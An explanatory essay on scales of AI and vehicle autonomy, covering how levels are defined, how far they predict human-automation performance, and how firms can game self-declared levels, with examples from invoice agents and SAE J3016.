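# Levels of AI autonomy in specific workflows: how they are defined, measured and set, and how interested parties can bend them

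## What a level of autonomy is

A level of autonomy is a step on an ordered scale that grades how much of a task a machine does without a person. *INSYTE*, a framework for classifying AI systems by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, surveys such scales for cars, ships, farm machinery, aircraft, mines, railways and medical systems. Most use a single sequence of levels, with a person doing nearly everything at the lowest and nobody in the loop at the highest. The levels need not be equally far apart, so one step up may change very little and the next may change who is responsible for an accident.

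### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is the extent to which a system does a task without a person's involvement. Capability is how well the system can do the task, regardless of how much autonomy it has. People often confuse the two because more capable systems tend to get more autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an AI agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as clicking a button or running code.

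In their first example, an agent does very well on benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare systems) but has low autonomy because it must consult its user before every action. In their second, an agent has no tool except a calculator but still has high autonomy, because it runs all day in the background of an application, doing sums without supervision.

An employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI at the oil company ExxonMobil. It rates each system on two five-step scales, one for what the system can do and one for what the company permits, and describes two working systems whose permitted level is one step below their capability.

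One system repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When told to "find and fix" the gaps, it can locate them, diagnose the cause and start the repair job. A person still approves the consequential actions, because a bad repair job can corrupt downstream data systems. The other system helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It can query databases and run equipment calculations unaided, but it is only allowed to advise. Its conclusions are hard to check against any outside record, and nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the part is down the well.

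So a product can have a low level of autonomy without being weak. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with regulated work, says that developers of high-stakes workflows often keep autonomy low on purpose, to build in review steps and keep decisions with people. It adds that data protection law or the EU's AI Act can require this for certain decisions.

It is less clear whether a weak system can have a high level. In the ExxonMobil table, a system's capability limits the level it is permitted, and a simple tool that returns a result when called may not go above the lowest level, where a person starts every run. The calculator agent would exceed that limit. Zheng and colleagues concede in the text that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The disagreement is probably about the size of the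 task, since sums are a small enough job for a weak system to do alone.

### Where the scales came from

Porter and colleagues trace the first such scale to factory automation in the 1950s. The scale that later authors usually cite is from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) recounts that a robot that did the whole job alone would have been attractive, but the two engineers judged that neither the devices nor the understanding to build one existed yet. They instead proposed "supervisory control", in which a person hands tasks to the machine and then monitors it, and they set out levels of automation to describe the options between manual control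 and full automation. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, adds that the levels were also a response to the habit at the time of describing systems as either automated or not.

The list usually circulates in a shortened form:

| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
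| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, without regard to the person |

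The steps describe different things. Steps 2 to 4 are about who draws up the choices, steps 5 and 6 are about consent, and steps 7 to 9 are about what the person learns afterwards. An operator who doesn't respond stops the action at step 5 but lets it through at step 6.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that a higher number always means more autonomy. A computer at step 3 only draws up a shortlist, but if the person has no other way to learn what the options are, the shortlist may determine the decision. They also separate two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency (getting by without outside help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). In their example, a machine at a slightly altered step 6 does all the work itself, but only at a person's request and with that person's approval. Its number makes it semi-autonomous, although it is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed.

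Much of this trouble comes from using the list beyond its original purpose. The original table ran to three pages, with separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied the short version to whole jobs and teams. Sheridan was surprised by how seriously people took the descriptions, and he notes in his textbook that those in the 1978 report were never meant as guidance for designers.

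*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own degree of automation, so a system has four settings instead of one number. A designer can heavily automate information gathering and leave the decision to a person. Porter and colleagues report that the European air traffic programme SESAR later turned the idea into numbered levels for each function. Johnson and colleagues accept that the functions differ but object that the model leaves out how they depend on one another. A person who decides using a machine's analysis relies on that analysis, even if the decision itself is not automated.

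### An example: paying supplier invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay its suppliers. This job is a workflow, a sequence of tasks: reading each invoice, matching it to a supplier and an order, assigning it to an account in the books, and paying it. Sometimes a supplier also writes to say that its bank details have changed. The company sets the following rules.

| Task | What the company lets the system do | Nearest step on the 1978 list |
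|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and match it to a supplier and an order | Do it alone and keep a log | 8 |
| Assign it to an account | Suggest one account | 4 |
| Pay it | Propose the payment, and send the money once a clerk approves | 5 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Nothing | 1 |

The system's level of autonomy depends on the task. Its average level of 4.5 is meaningless because the steps between levels are not equal and the tasks carry different risks. Capability alone does not determine a task's level either. Changing bank details is technically the easiest task in the table, since it only requires overwriting an account number. The company forbids it because a forged letter asking for payments to go to a new account is a common fraud, and the money may be gone before anyone notices.

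The clerk's consent is an approval step, a point at which the system must wait for a person before acting. The company may also limit the system to invoices in euros from suppliers already on file, and those stated conditions are its operating domain. An invoice that is in yen or has an unreadable scan goes to a clerk's queue. This is the fallback, the plan for what happens and who takes over when the system cannot continue.

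The company can change the levels without changing the software or its capability. It might let the system pay anything under €200 without asking, review the results after six months, and then raise the limit or withdraw the permission. Zheng and colleagues consider this a main advantage of grading permission separately from capability, since an organisation can loosen or tighten control without reassessing the system.

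Real products show the same unevenness. Microsoft offers a Payables Agent in its business software Dynamics 365 Business Central and describes it as autonomous. The agent watches a mailbox for invoices, extracts the data, matches the supplier, suggests accounts and prepares a draft purchase invoice for a person to review. Microsoft states that the agent posts no documents, so it never makes the final entry in the books. The word "autonomous" fits the reading and matching but not the paying. If a user instructs it to, the agent can also create a new supplier record when an invoice matches none on file. A careful finance department would want to assess that task separately, because fake suppliers are another familiar way to steal from a company.

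A machine's level of autonomy depends on the size of the task as much as its kind. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Their example is the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, in which driverless cars had to navigate a set course. A car that completed the course was fully autonomous there but might have been unable to fetch groceries. A car that could follow the road but not cope with traffic was only semi-autonomous, but it would have counted as fully autonomous if the task had been redefined as following an empty road. They conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation. Whoever defines the task therefore has a good deal of influence over the level.

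### What people use a level for

Porter and colleagues credit the scales with helping people compare systems and plan development, which are fairly harmless uses. But a level can also determine who takes the blame, what checks a product must pass, what someone pays for it and what its maker may say about it. In each case, someone can gain or lose depending on which level is assigned.

Responsibility is the clearest example. In the ExxonMobil scheme, failures at low levels of permitted autonomy are slips that the user can correct on the spot. At higher levels they are design faults, and at the top level the organisation that delegated the authority is responsible for them. If the invoice system pays a forged bill, attention falls on the clerk who approved it or, if the rules allowed payment without approval, on whoever wrote the rules or sold the software. A software seller therefore has a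 reason to describe the product as requiring human approval, even where the clerk has no time to check the bills. The driving scale raises the same issue about who must watch the road.

Levels can also determine which checks a system needs. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defends gradations because a rule without them would treat a program that runs a fixed routine the same as one that acts independently, and would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a company's own agents into three risk tiers, using twelve risk scores and a five-level autonomy scale. An agent at the top level, where the user can only monitor it, goes into the high-risk tier whatever its other scores, and the controls for that tier include third-party validation.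 An agent one level down, which still asks for approval in specified risky situations, can stay in the middle tier if none of its twelve scores is high. The person filling in the form selects the level, so a firm that wants to avoid outside validation has an incentive to choose the lower one by pointing to an approval step somewhere in the agent's design.

Payment can create the opposite incentive. A seller that charges for each invoice handled "without human touch" gains if those words are read loosely, while its customer gains if they are read strictly. Sellers are also tempted to claim more autonomy in advertising. Porter and colleagues cite the name "Autopilot" for a car at Level 2 of the driving scale, where the driver must still supervise, and research finding that the name led people to believe, without justification, that the car was safer. The same firm may well want to claim a low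 level when the system's risk is assessed. Porter and colleagues also describe this abuse, in which a system passes for low risk because it is "just" a Level 1 or Level 2, although it works in a fast-changing environment that makes it hard to control.

A level number has meaning only within its own scale. Porter and colleagues note that a Level 3 car relies on a human as its fallback, while a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. It therefore matters who writes the scale. Often that is a standards body, an organisation that writes and maintains agreed technical definitions or requirements. Placing a product on the scale is a separate job. If the firm does this with no outside check, the result is a self-declaration. An assessor is the person or body that checks a claimed level.

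A standard is captured when it or its enforcement serves the firms it governs rather than the people it exists to protect. For example, a committee full of accounting-software companies might define "human approval" of invoices so loosely that one click on a batch of 500 payments would count.

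## Scales for AI agents in general, and what a single number hides

Most autonomy scales are designed for a single industry. Since 2023, researchers have also published scales for any AI agent, but they disagree about what should determine a system's level. Some use the role left to the user, while others use the system's ability or the share of the work it does alone.

### Levels named after the user's role

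Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels of autonomy after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a computer that it shares with the user. At every level, the user makes the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the user keeps |
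|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user does the research | Runs the whole job; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does its share of the tasks alongside the user | Can edit the plan and the agent's work, reassign tasks and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, stopping to ask which topics to explore further | Can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
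| 4 | Approver | Does the research, asking only for things like a password or a yes to the report's format | Chooses beforehand which actions need approval, then approves or rejects them |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with code and charts | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

The user probably loses the most control in the step from Level 2 to Level 3. If a Level 2 agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over and finish the job. At Level 3 the user may not be able to take over, and has to ask the agent to correct itself. Between Levels 3 and 4, the agent's questions change. A Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while a Level 4 agent picks a bulleted format and asks for confirmation.

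People can easily answer a yes-or-no question without thinking. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem at Level 4. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval carries similar risks to an agent that needs no approval. Two adjacent levels can therefore have very different definitions but work in nearly the same way in a busy office.

Feng and colleagues expect the risks of Level 5 agents to outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions are work so complex that a user's corrections would make it worse, and closed environments where mistakes can't affect the outside world. They consider Level 1 a good fit for Microsoft Copilot, which mostly stays in the background until the user invokes it. They put OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a computer on the user's behalf, at Level 2. Their examples date from June 2025.

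Because the model, tools and computer stay the same in the example, only the developers' choices separate one level from the next. This is good support for the claim that autonomy is a design decision, at least for capable agents, since a developer can always add a point where the agent must stop and ask. The support is weaker for raising autonomy, because removing those points from a weak agent raises its level but may leave it useless for tasks harder than the calculator agent's sums. Feng and colleagues' proposed test of an agent's level, assisted evaluation, also depends on capability, because it measures the least help an agent needs to reach a pass mark.

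They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent that takes instructions from another agent at every step is therefore at Level 1, even if no person is watching either of them. A buyer can't assume that Level 1 means a person is in control.

### Levels tied to ability

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind link autonomy more closely to capability in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can. They first grade performance, rating narrow and general systems separately. A Level 1 system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to match the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. They rated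 AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at Level 5 for that one task, and the chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1 as general systems.

The paper then describes six levels of autonomy and estimates the performance an AI needs for each one. An AI that summarises documents or writes code when asked is possible with a narrow system at the 50th percentile. A fully autonomous agent probably needs a general system at the 99th percentile or above. These estimates are judgements, which the paper marks as "possible" or "likely". The paper also lists autonomous personal assistants as not yet possible, but that entry has become dated since OpenAI and others released agents that use computers.

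Morris and colleagues agree with Feng and colleagues that capability does not determine a system's level of autonomy. Designers may choose less autonomy than a system could handle, or even no AI at all, as when someone is learning to drive or taking a driving test. The two groups disagree about whether capability limits how autonomous a system can be. Morris and colleagues hold that full autonomy requires a very capable system, while Feng and colleagues already count the calculator agent as highly autonomous.

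In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also treat autonomy as a capacity, the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt their six levels from the driving scale.

| Level | Role of the user (Feng) | Role of the AI (Morris) | Tasks and oversight (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | None | Acts only as a person dictates |
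| 1 | Operator | Tool for minor sub-tasks | Automates one task; a person directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant, when asked | Automates a range of tasks; a person stays ready to take control |
| 3 | Consultant | Equal collaborator | Does most tasks; a person gives input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Approver | Expert that leads the work | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; a person oversees the exceptions |
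| 5 | Observer | Fully autonomous agent | Does all tasks without oversight |

The word "consultant" appears in two columns with nearly opposite meanings. In one column the AI is the consultant and waits for someone to ask, while in the other the user is the consultant and the AI runs the job. A seller who advertises a "consultant-level" agent could mean either.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels combine two changes, with the agent taking on more of the tasks and the person supervising less. This makes an unsupervised calculator hard to place. It might be at Level 1, because it automates only one task, or at Level 5, because it does all of its work without oversight.

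### One product at several levels

Pasting a long document into ChatGPT in 2023 and asking for a summary would be Level 1 by Feng and colleagues' definitions, because the user runs the job and the chatbot only responds. Morris and colleagues give almost the same case, a language model summarising a set of documents, as an example of Level 2 autonomy, although they place ChatGPT only at Level 1 on their performance scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also place ChatGPT-3.5 at Level 2, because a person has to start each task and check the output.

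Part of the gap comes from numbering, because Feng and colleagues have no Level 0. But the two Level 2 ratings also describe different situations. Morris and colleagues use Level 2 for an AI that plays a substantial role when someone calls on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it for a system whose user must be ready to take control at any time, which poorly describes a chatbot that stops after every answer.

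The level can also change with the use. Morris and colleagues put social conversation with an AI-generated personality at Level 3, one level above summaries. A person who uses the same chatbot first for summaries and then for company moves it up a level without any change to the software.

### What the level leaves out

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's autonomy along with its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality (the range of tasks it can do). They apply these ratings to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and to three other systems.

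| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy level, but AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board, while Claude can control a web browser and send commands to other software. A rule based only on autonomy level would treat them the same.

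The efficacy rating has a similar problem, because it combines how much an agent can change with where it acts. An agent with limited power over physical objects gets a 3, as does one with almost complete control of a simulated world. The categories also fit office software badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which a person has to turn the agent's output into a real effect. It is unclear where a system that pays suppliers by bank transfer belongs, since it isn't in a simulation, moves no physical objects and may not need a person to carry out its decisions.

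Damir Safin and Dian Balta, who work at a research institute in Munich, handle office work better in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They keep Feng and colleagues' five levels for autonomy and add five levels of agency, meaning what the system can reach and affect:

1. It works only with the text that someone gives it.
2. It can use safe internal tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
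3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final legal filing.

Whether someone can reverse an action depends on the action itself, and human approval affects only the autonomy level. In the invoice example from the previous section, drafting a payment is at agency Level 4 and sending it is at Level 5, whether or not a clerk approves it.

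Safin and Balta compare two systems that would be hard to rank with a single number. One can update official records or send formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step, so it has high agency and low autonomy. The other has high autonomy and low agency, because it scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard but cannot alter any official record. Safin and Balta consider both workable under strict rules. They are much more doubtful about a system with high agency and high autonomy, such as one that carries out an entire procurement process and writes to the official records without anyone signing off.

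Feng and colleagues say that developers can set autonomy and agency independently. Safin and Balta accept the distinction but argue that regulated organisations have to consider the two together. They reason that when an agent works with less supervision, people have fewer chances to catch its errors, so its powers should be narrower. The argument is sensible, but they offer it as a sketch and assume no formal relationship between autonomy and agency in their diagram of the trade-off.

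Safin and Balta also changed the scale they borrowed from Feng and colleagues. Their Level 5 supervisor can intervene and reviews the exceptions that the system flags, whereas the Level 5 user in the original scale can only switch the agent off. An organisation that moved from Safin and Balta's version to the original could lose a safeguard while staying at Level 5.

Separate ratings are older than today's AI agents. Porter and colleagues describe ALFUS, a framework produced for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2005. It rates unmanned systems separately on mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from a human operator. A robot that inspects an empty warehouse without help may be as independent as one that searches a collapsed building without help, but it works in a much simpler environment.

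Porter and colleagues go further with INSYTE, which has eight ratings with six possible levels each. One of their reasons is that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy rating merges freedom from intervention with freedom from oversight, although a system may run for weeks without needing help while somebody watches it constantly. INSYTE allows about 1.7 million profiles, so it describes systems much more precisely than one number does, but the results are hard to remember or write into a contract.

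The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, wanted to drop levels altogether. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, concluded that the department's studies of autonomy levels were not much help to designers. It recommended that designers state which decisions the person makes and which the computer makes, and accept that this division may change during a mission.

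Some industries reached a similar conclusion through experience. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a 2013 report on cockpit automation for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Several airlines had begun with policies that ranked automation in strict levels, but they found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations, which don't form a single ladder. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the right combination for the situation. The paper also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful.

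### Do levels predict anything?

A level would be more useful if it predicted how well a person and a machine will work together. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with simpler automation than today's agents. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, a prediction named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works. When it fails, people should do worse than they would have with less automation, because they have lost track of what is going on.

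Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results where the differences were statistically significant, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means a perfect match, −1 means the rankings ran in opposite directions, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

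| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person takes over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help with routine work and hurt recovery from failure. The evidence on workload was the weakest, since two experiments found that workload rose with automation and four found no relationship.

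The trade-off was sharper when automation went from analysing information to helping choose the action. In the experiments that included this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Those figures come from at most six experiments, so their exact size means little. But if the pattern is real, it would matter more whether an invoice system only points out a suspicious bill or also chooses what to do about it than how many steps it automates in total.

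The meta-analysis compared more automation with less within each experiment, so it does not validate any particular scale or show what to expect from a "Level 3" system. The method also couldn't rank a system that automates analysis heavily against one that automates the decision lightly, though designers often face that choice and a single level is supposed to settle it.

Another weakness, as Jamieson and Skraaning note, is that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of those four, worse in one and no different in two. They conclude that the prediction may hold for simple laboratory tasks, but there is little evidence for it in complex jobs.

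*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) also reports results from nuclear power plant simulators, where the automation helped people carry out operating procedures. In a first experiment, more automation made routine work more efficient. It had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

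The second experiment used licensed crews and realistic tasks. According to *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), the crews were more aware of the situation with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The failure was a valve that did not close, while the automation that guided the crews kept working. One would expect working automation to help people deal with a broken valve. They also object that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. The study had only eight crews in each condition, which might be too few to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. The operators' ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the prediction.

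The point about the valve is strong, and it makes the second experiment poor evidence about what happens when automation itself fails. But it does not resolve the weakness in the meta-analysis. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they call the question open. Buyers of AI agents have even less evidence, because none of these experiments tested an agent built on a modern language model.

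Predictions also depend on people being able to agree on a system's level. Jamieson and Skraaning revisited a 1998 simulator study in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios as high or low automation. They tried to reproduce the classifications from records of how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how much the operators had done by hand. None of their formulas matched the experts' judgement, and by changing the formula they could justify almost any classification. A firm could likewise choose a formula that gives the level it wants.

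### The case for a rough shared vocabulary

Defenders of levels often concede much of this. The engineer David Kaber acknowledges that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results, but he still finds levels handy and argues that researchers should not discard them before they have a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning, in their response to him, argue that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly, especially in safety-critical work. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, takes a middle position, arguing that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns.

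The defence of levels for AI agents is mostly that they help people communicate. Morris and colleagues hope that their levels will give people a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, as the driving levels do. Such a language is needed because, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) find in *Defining AI Agents*, the word "agent" still has no standard definition, and OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different properties when they use it. They cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how much it might do. Even a rough label describing what was expected of those users would have helped them.

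A common language only works if people use the words in the same way, and so far they don't, as "consultant" and the two versions of Level 5 show. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the Levels of AGI as a first step and proposes comparing AI systems with a list of human cognitive abilities. This may give the performance levels a firmer basis, but it would not settle how much freedom an agent should have in a particular job.

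The defenders of a single number are probably right about quick comparisons, where eight ratings are too many and one number is better than a vague claim that a product is "autonomous". The number is much less suitable as the only trigger for a rule or a payment. A short description can fix much of this problem. A buyer learns little about an invoice system from "Level 4", but can check each part of "A clerk approves every payment, payments are hard to reverse, and the system handles only euro invoices from known suppliers", which still fits on a label.

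## Driving: a scale on which manufacturers place themselves

The best-known autonomy scale is the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering association, first issued it in January 2014 as document J3016. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. J3016 is voluntary and sets no requirements for vehicles, but regulators refer to it in their own rules, so a feature's level can determine whether its maker needs a permit. In most cases, the maker assigns that level itself.

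### How J3016 assigns a level

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases its levels on who does the "dynamic driving task". This task includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing a destination. To be on the scale, a feature must also do its share of the task continuously. Automatic emergency braking is excluded because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

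| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

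The columns, read in order, determine a feature's level. A feature that controls only steering or only speed is at Level 1. If it controls both but leaves any of the watching to the driver, it is at Level 2. If it does all the watching but may need a person when something fails, it is at Level 3. Level 4 requires that the feature can reach a safe state by itself, for example by stopping on the shoulder. Level 5 also requires that it has no special limits on where it works.

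Level 3 is the first level at which the driver can stop paying attention. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained the difference from Level 2 in a 2021 interview with SAE International, using General Motors' Super Cruise as an example. Super Cruise steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but it is still a Level 2 feature because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. A camera monitors the driver's face, and the feature turns off if the driver is not attentive enough.

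At Level 3 the person may do something else until the car signals them to take over. Wendling says the car must therefore handle anything urgent itself and hand over only afterwards. A Level 3 car may sometimes be able to pull over without help, but it can't guarantee this. Her example is a failure on a bridge with no shoulder, which a Level 4 car would have to handle without help.

The kind of remote help a car gets also affects its level, though passengers might not notice the difference. Suppose a driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and would have to cross a double yellow line to pass. Wendling classes the car as Level 3 if someone in a control room steers it round with a joystick, and as Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre.

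Levels apply to individual features, so one car may have a Level 2 feature that works on most city streets and a Level 4 feature that only parks it in a particular garage.

### Who maintains the scale

SAE's On-Road Automated Driving Committee maintains J3016. The committee's members are volunteers who, under SAE's rules, take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. For the 2021 revision, they worked with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in a joint group that had representatives from nine countries, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Wendling says the earlier text contained a lot of North American jargon because Americans had written most of it.

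The 2021 revision clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote driving and remote assistance. It also grouped the lower levels as "driver support", to draw what Wendling calls a very bright line between them and the automated driving systems of Levels 3 to 5.

SAE published another revision on 20 September 2026. The new *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) keeps the six levels but replaces their short names with longer descriptions.

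| Level | Name in 2021 | Description in 2026, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver support for steering and speed, with continual supervision by the driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Automated driving under defined conditions; a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | High driving automation | Automated driving under defined conditions; no person needs to drive to mitigate risk |

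SAE warns that these descriptions do not replace the definitions in the body of the document. Still, the description of Level 2 no longer uses the word "automation" and now mentions the driver's supervision, which should make it less attractive to advertisers. SAE also states that J3016 is not a safety standard, so a Level 4 car can still drive badly.

### The design-intent rule

SAE defines each person's role by what the system's design requires of them, and the 2026 revision keeps this principle. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is therefore still the driver. The 2021 version also bases the system's level on its design, with a rule that the level "corresponds to the feature's production design intent".

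Without the design-intent rule, any developer could avoid the laws on testing driverless cars by putting someone in the driver's seat. Suppose a company is developing a robotaxi, and during road tests an employee sits behind the wheel to stop it from hitting anything. Judged only by what happens in the car, the robotaxi is a Level 2 system with an attentive driver. Under the rule, it is Level 4 from the first test, because the company intends to put a Level 4 system into service.

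An outsider can't tell a car's level by watching it. Two cars could run the same software and behave identically but have different levels, because one maker plans to remove the driver and the other does not. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, which J3016 lists among its references, sets out a method for sorting features into levels. But to classify a feature correctly, the researchers needed a description of its proper use, which they would have to get from the manufacturer.

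US Department of Transportation policy once explicitly made manufacturers responsible for determining their systems' levels, as Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported in 2016. The road safety agency NHTSA would review the results and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed.

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, takes a more favorable view of self-declaration. It describes a stated level and operating domain as the developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do. This works well when a firm claims Level 4, since people can hold it to the claim when the car needs human help. A firm that claims Level 2 has promised very little and left the driver responsible for the rest, so people have less to hold it to.

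### Uber and Tesla in California

California requires permits to test or deploy autonomous vehicles, and its regulations treat Levels 3, 4 and 5 as autonomous. In December 2016 Uber began testing cars that it called self-driving in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under the law because a person had to monitor them. The state revoked the cars' registrations within days, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

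In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls why he had criticised Uber. California's rules cover the testing of autonomous vehicles with a driver, so they would apply to nothing if a driver's presence meant that a vehicle wasn't autonomous. He had been easier on Tesla's Autopilot in 2016. He reasoned that Uber's cars were on the road to develop its technology, while Teslas were there mainly because their occupants wanted to go somewhere, and that Tesla did not call them self-driving.

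By late 2020 that distinction was harder to draw. Tesla had given a few customers a beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that could drive on city streets under the driver's supervision. In letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Tesla described the vehicle as firmly rooted in "SAE Level 2 capability" and said the final public release would also be Level 2. It also promised not to deploy any autonomous feature without a permit.

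Tesla had a reasonable case for Level 2. It warned testers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at once. Under J3016, a system that depends on a driver's constant attention is Level 2. The statement about the final release also addresses the design-intent rule, because it covers the product Tesla meant to sell, not only the trial version.

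William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, argued the opposite in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). They compared J3016's definition of Level 4 with Tesla's public description of FSD, which said the system "is designed to" make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". They reasoned that if nobody has to act, the car must be doing the whole driving task, including the fallback. They took the words "is designed to" as evidence of intent. In their view, the driver's presence made no difference, because under J3016 a Level 4 feature does not become Level 2 when a test driver supervises it.

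They also noted that one of Tesla's letters discussed what the software could currently do, whereas the design-intent rule depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. They added that describing a car as rooted in Level 2 might only mean that the path to Level 4 starts there. They dismissed the statement about a final release because it did not give the beta's own level, and because Tesla might keep the software in beta forever.

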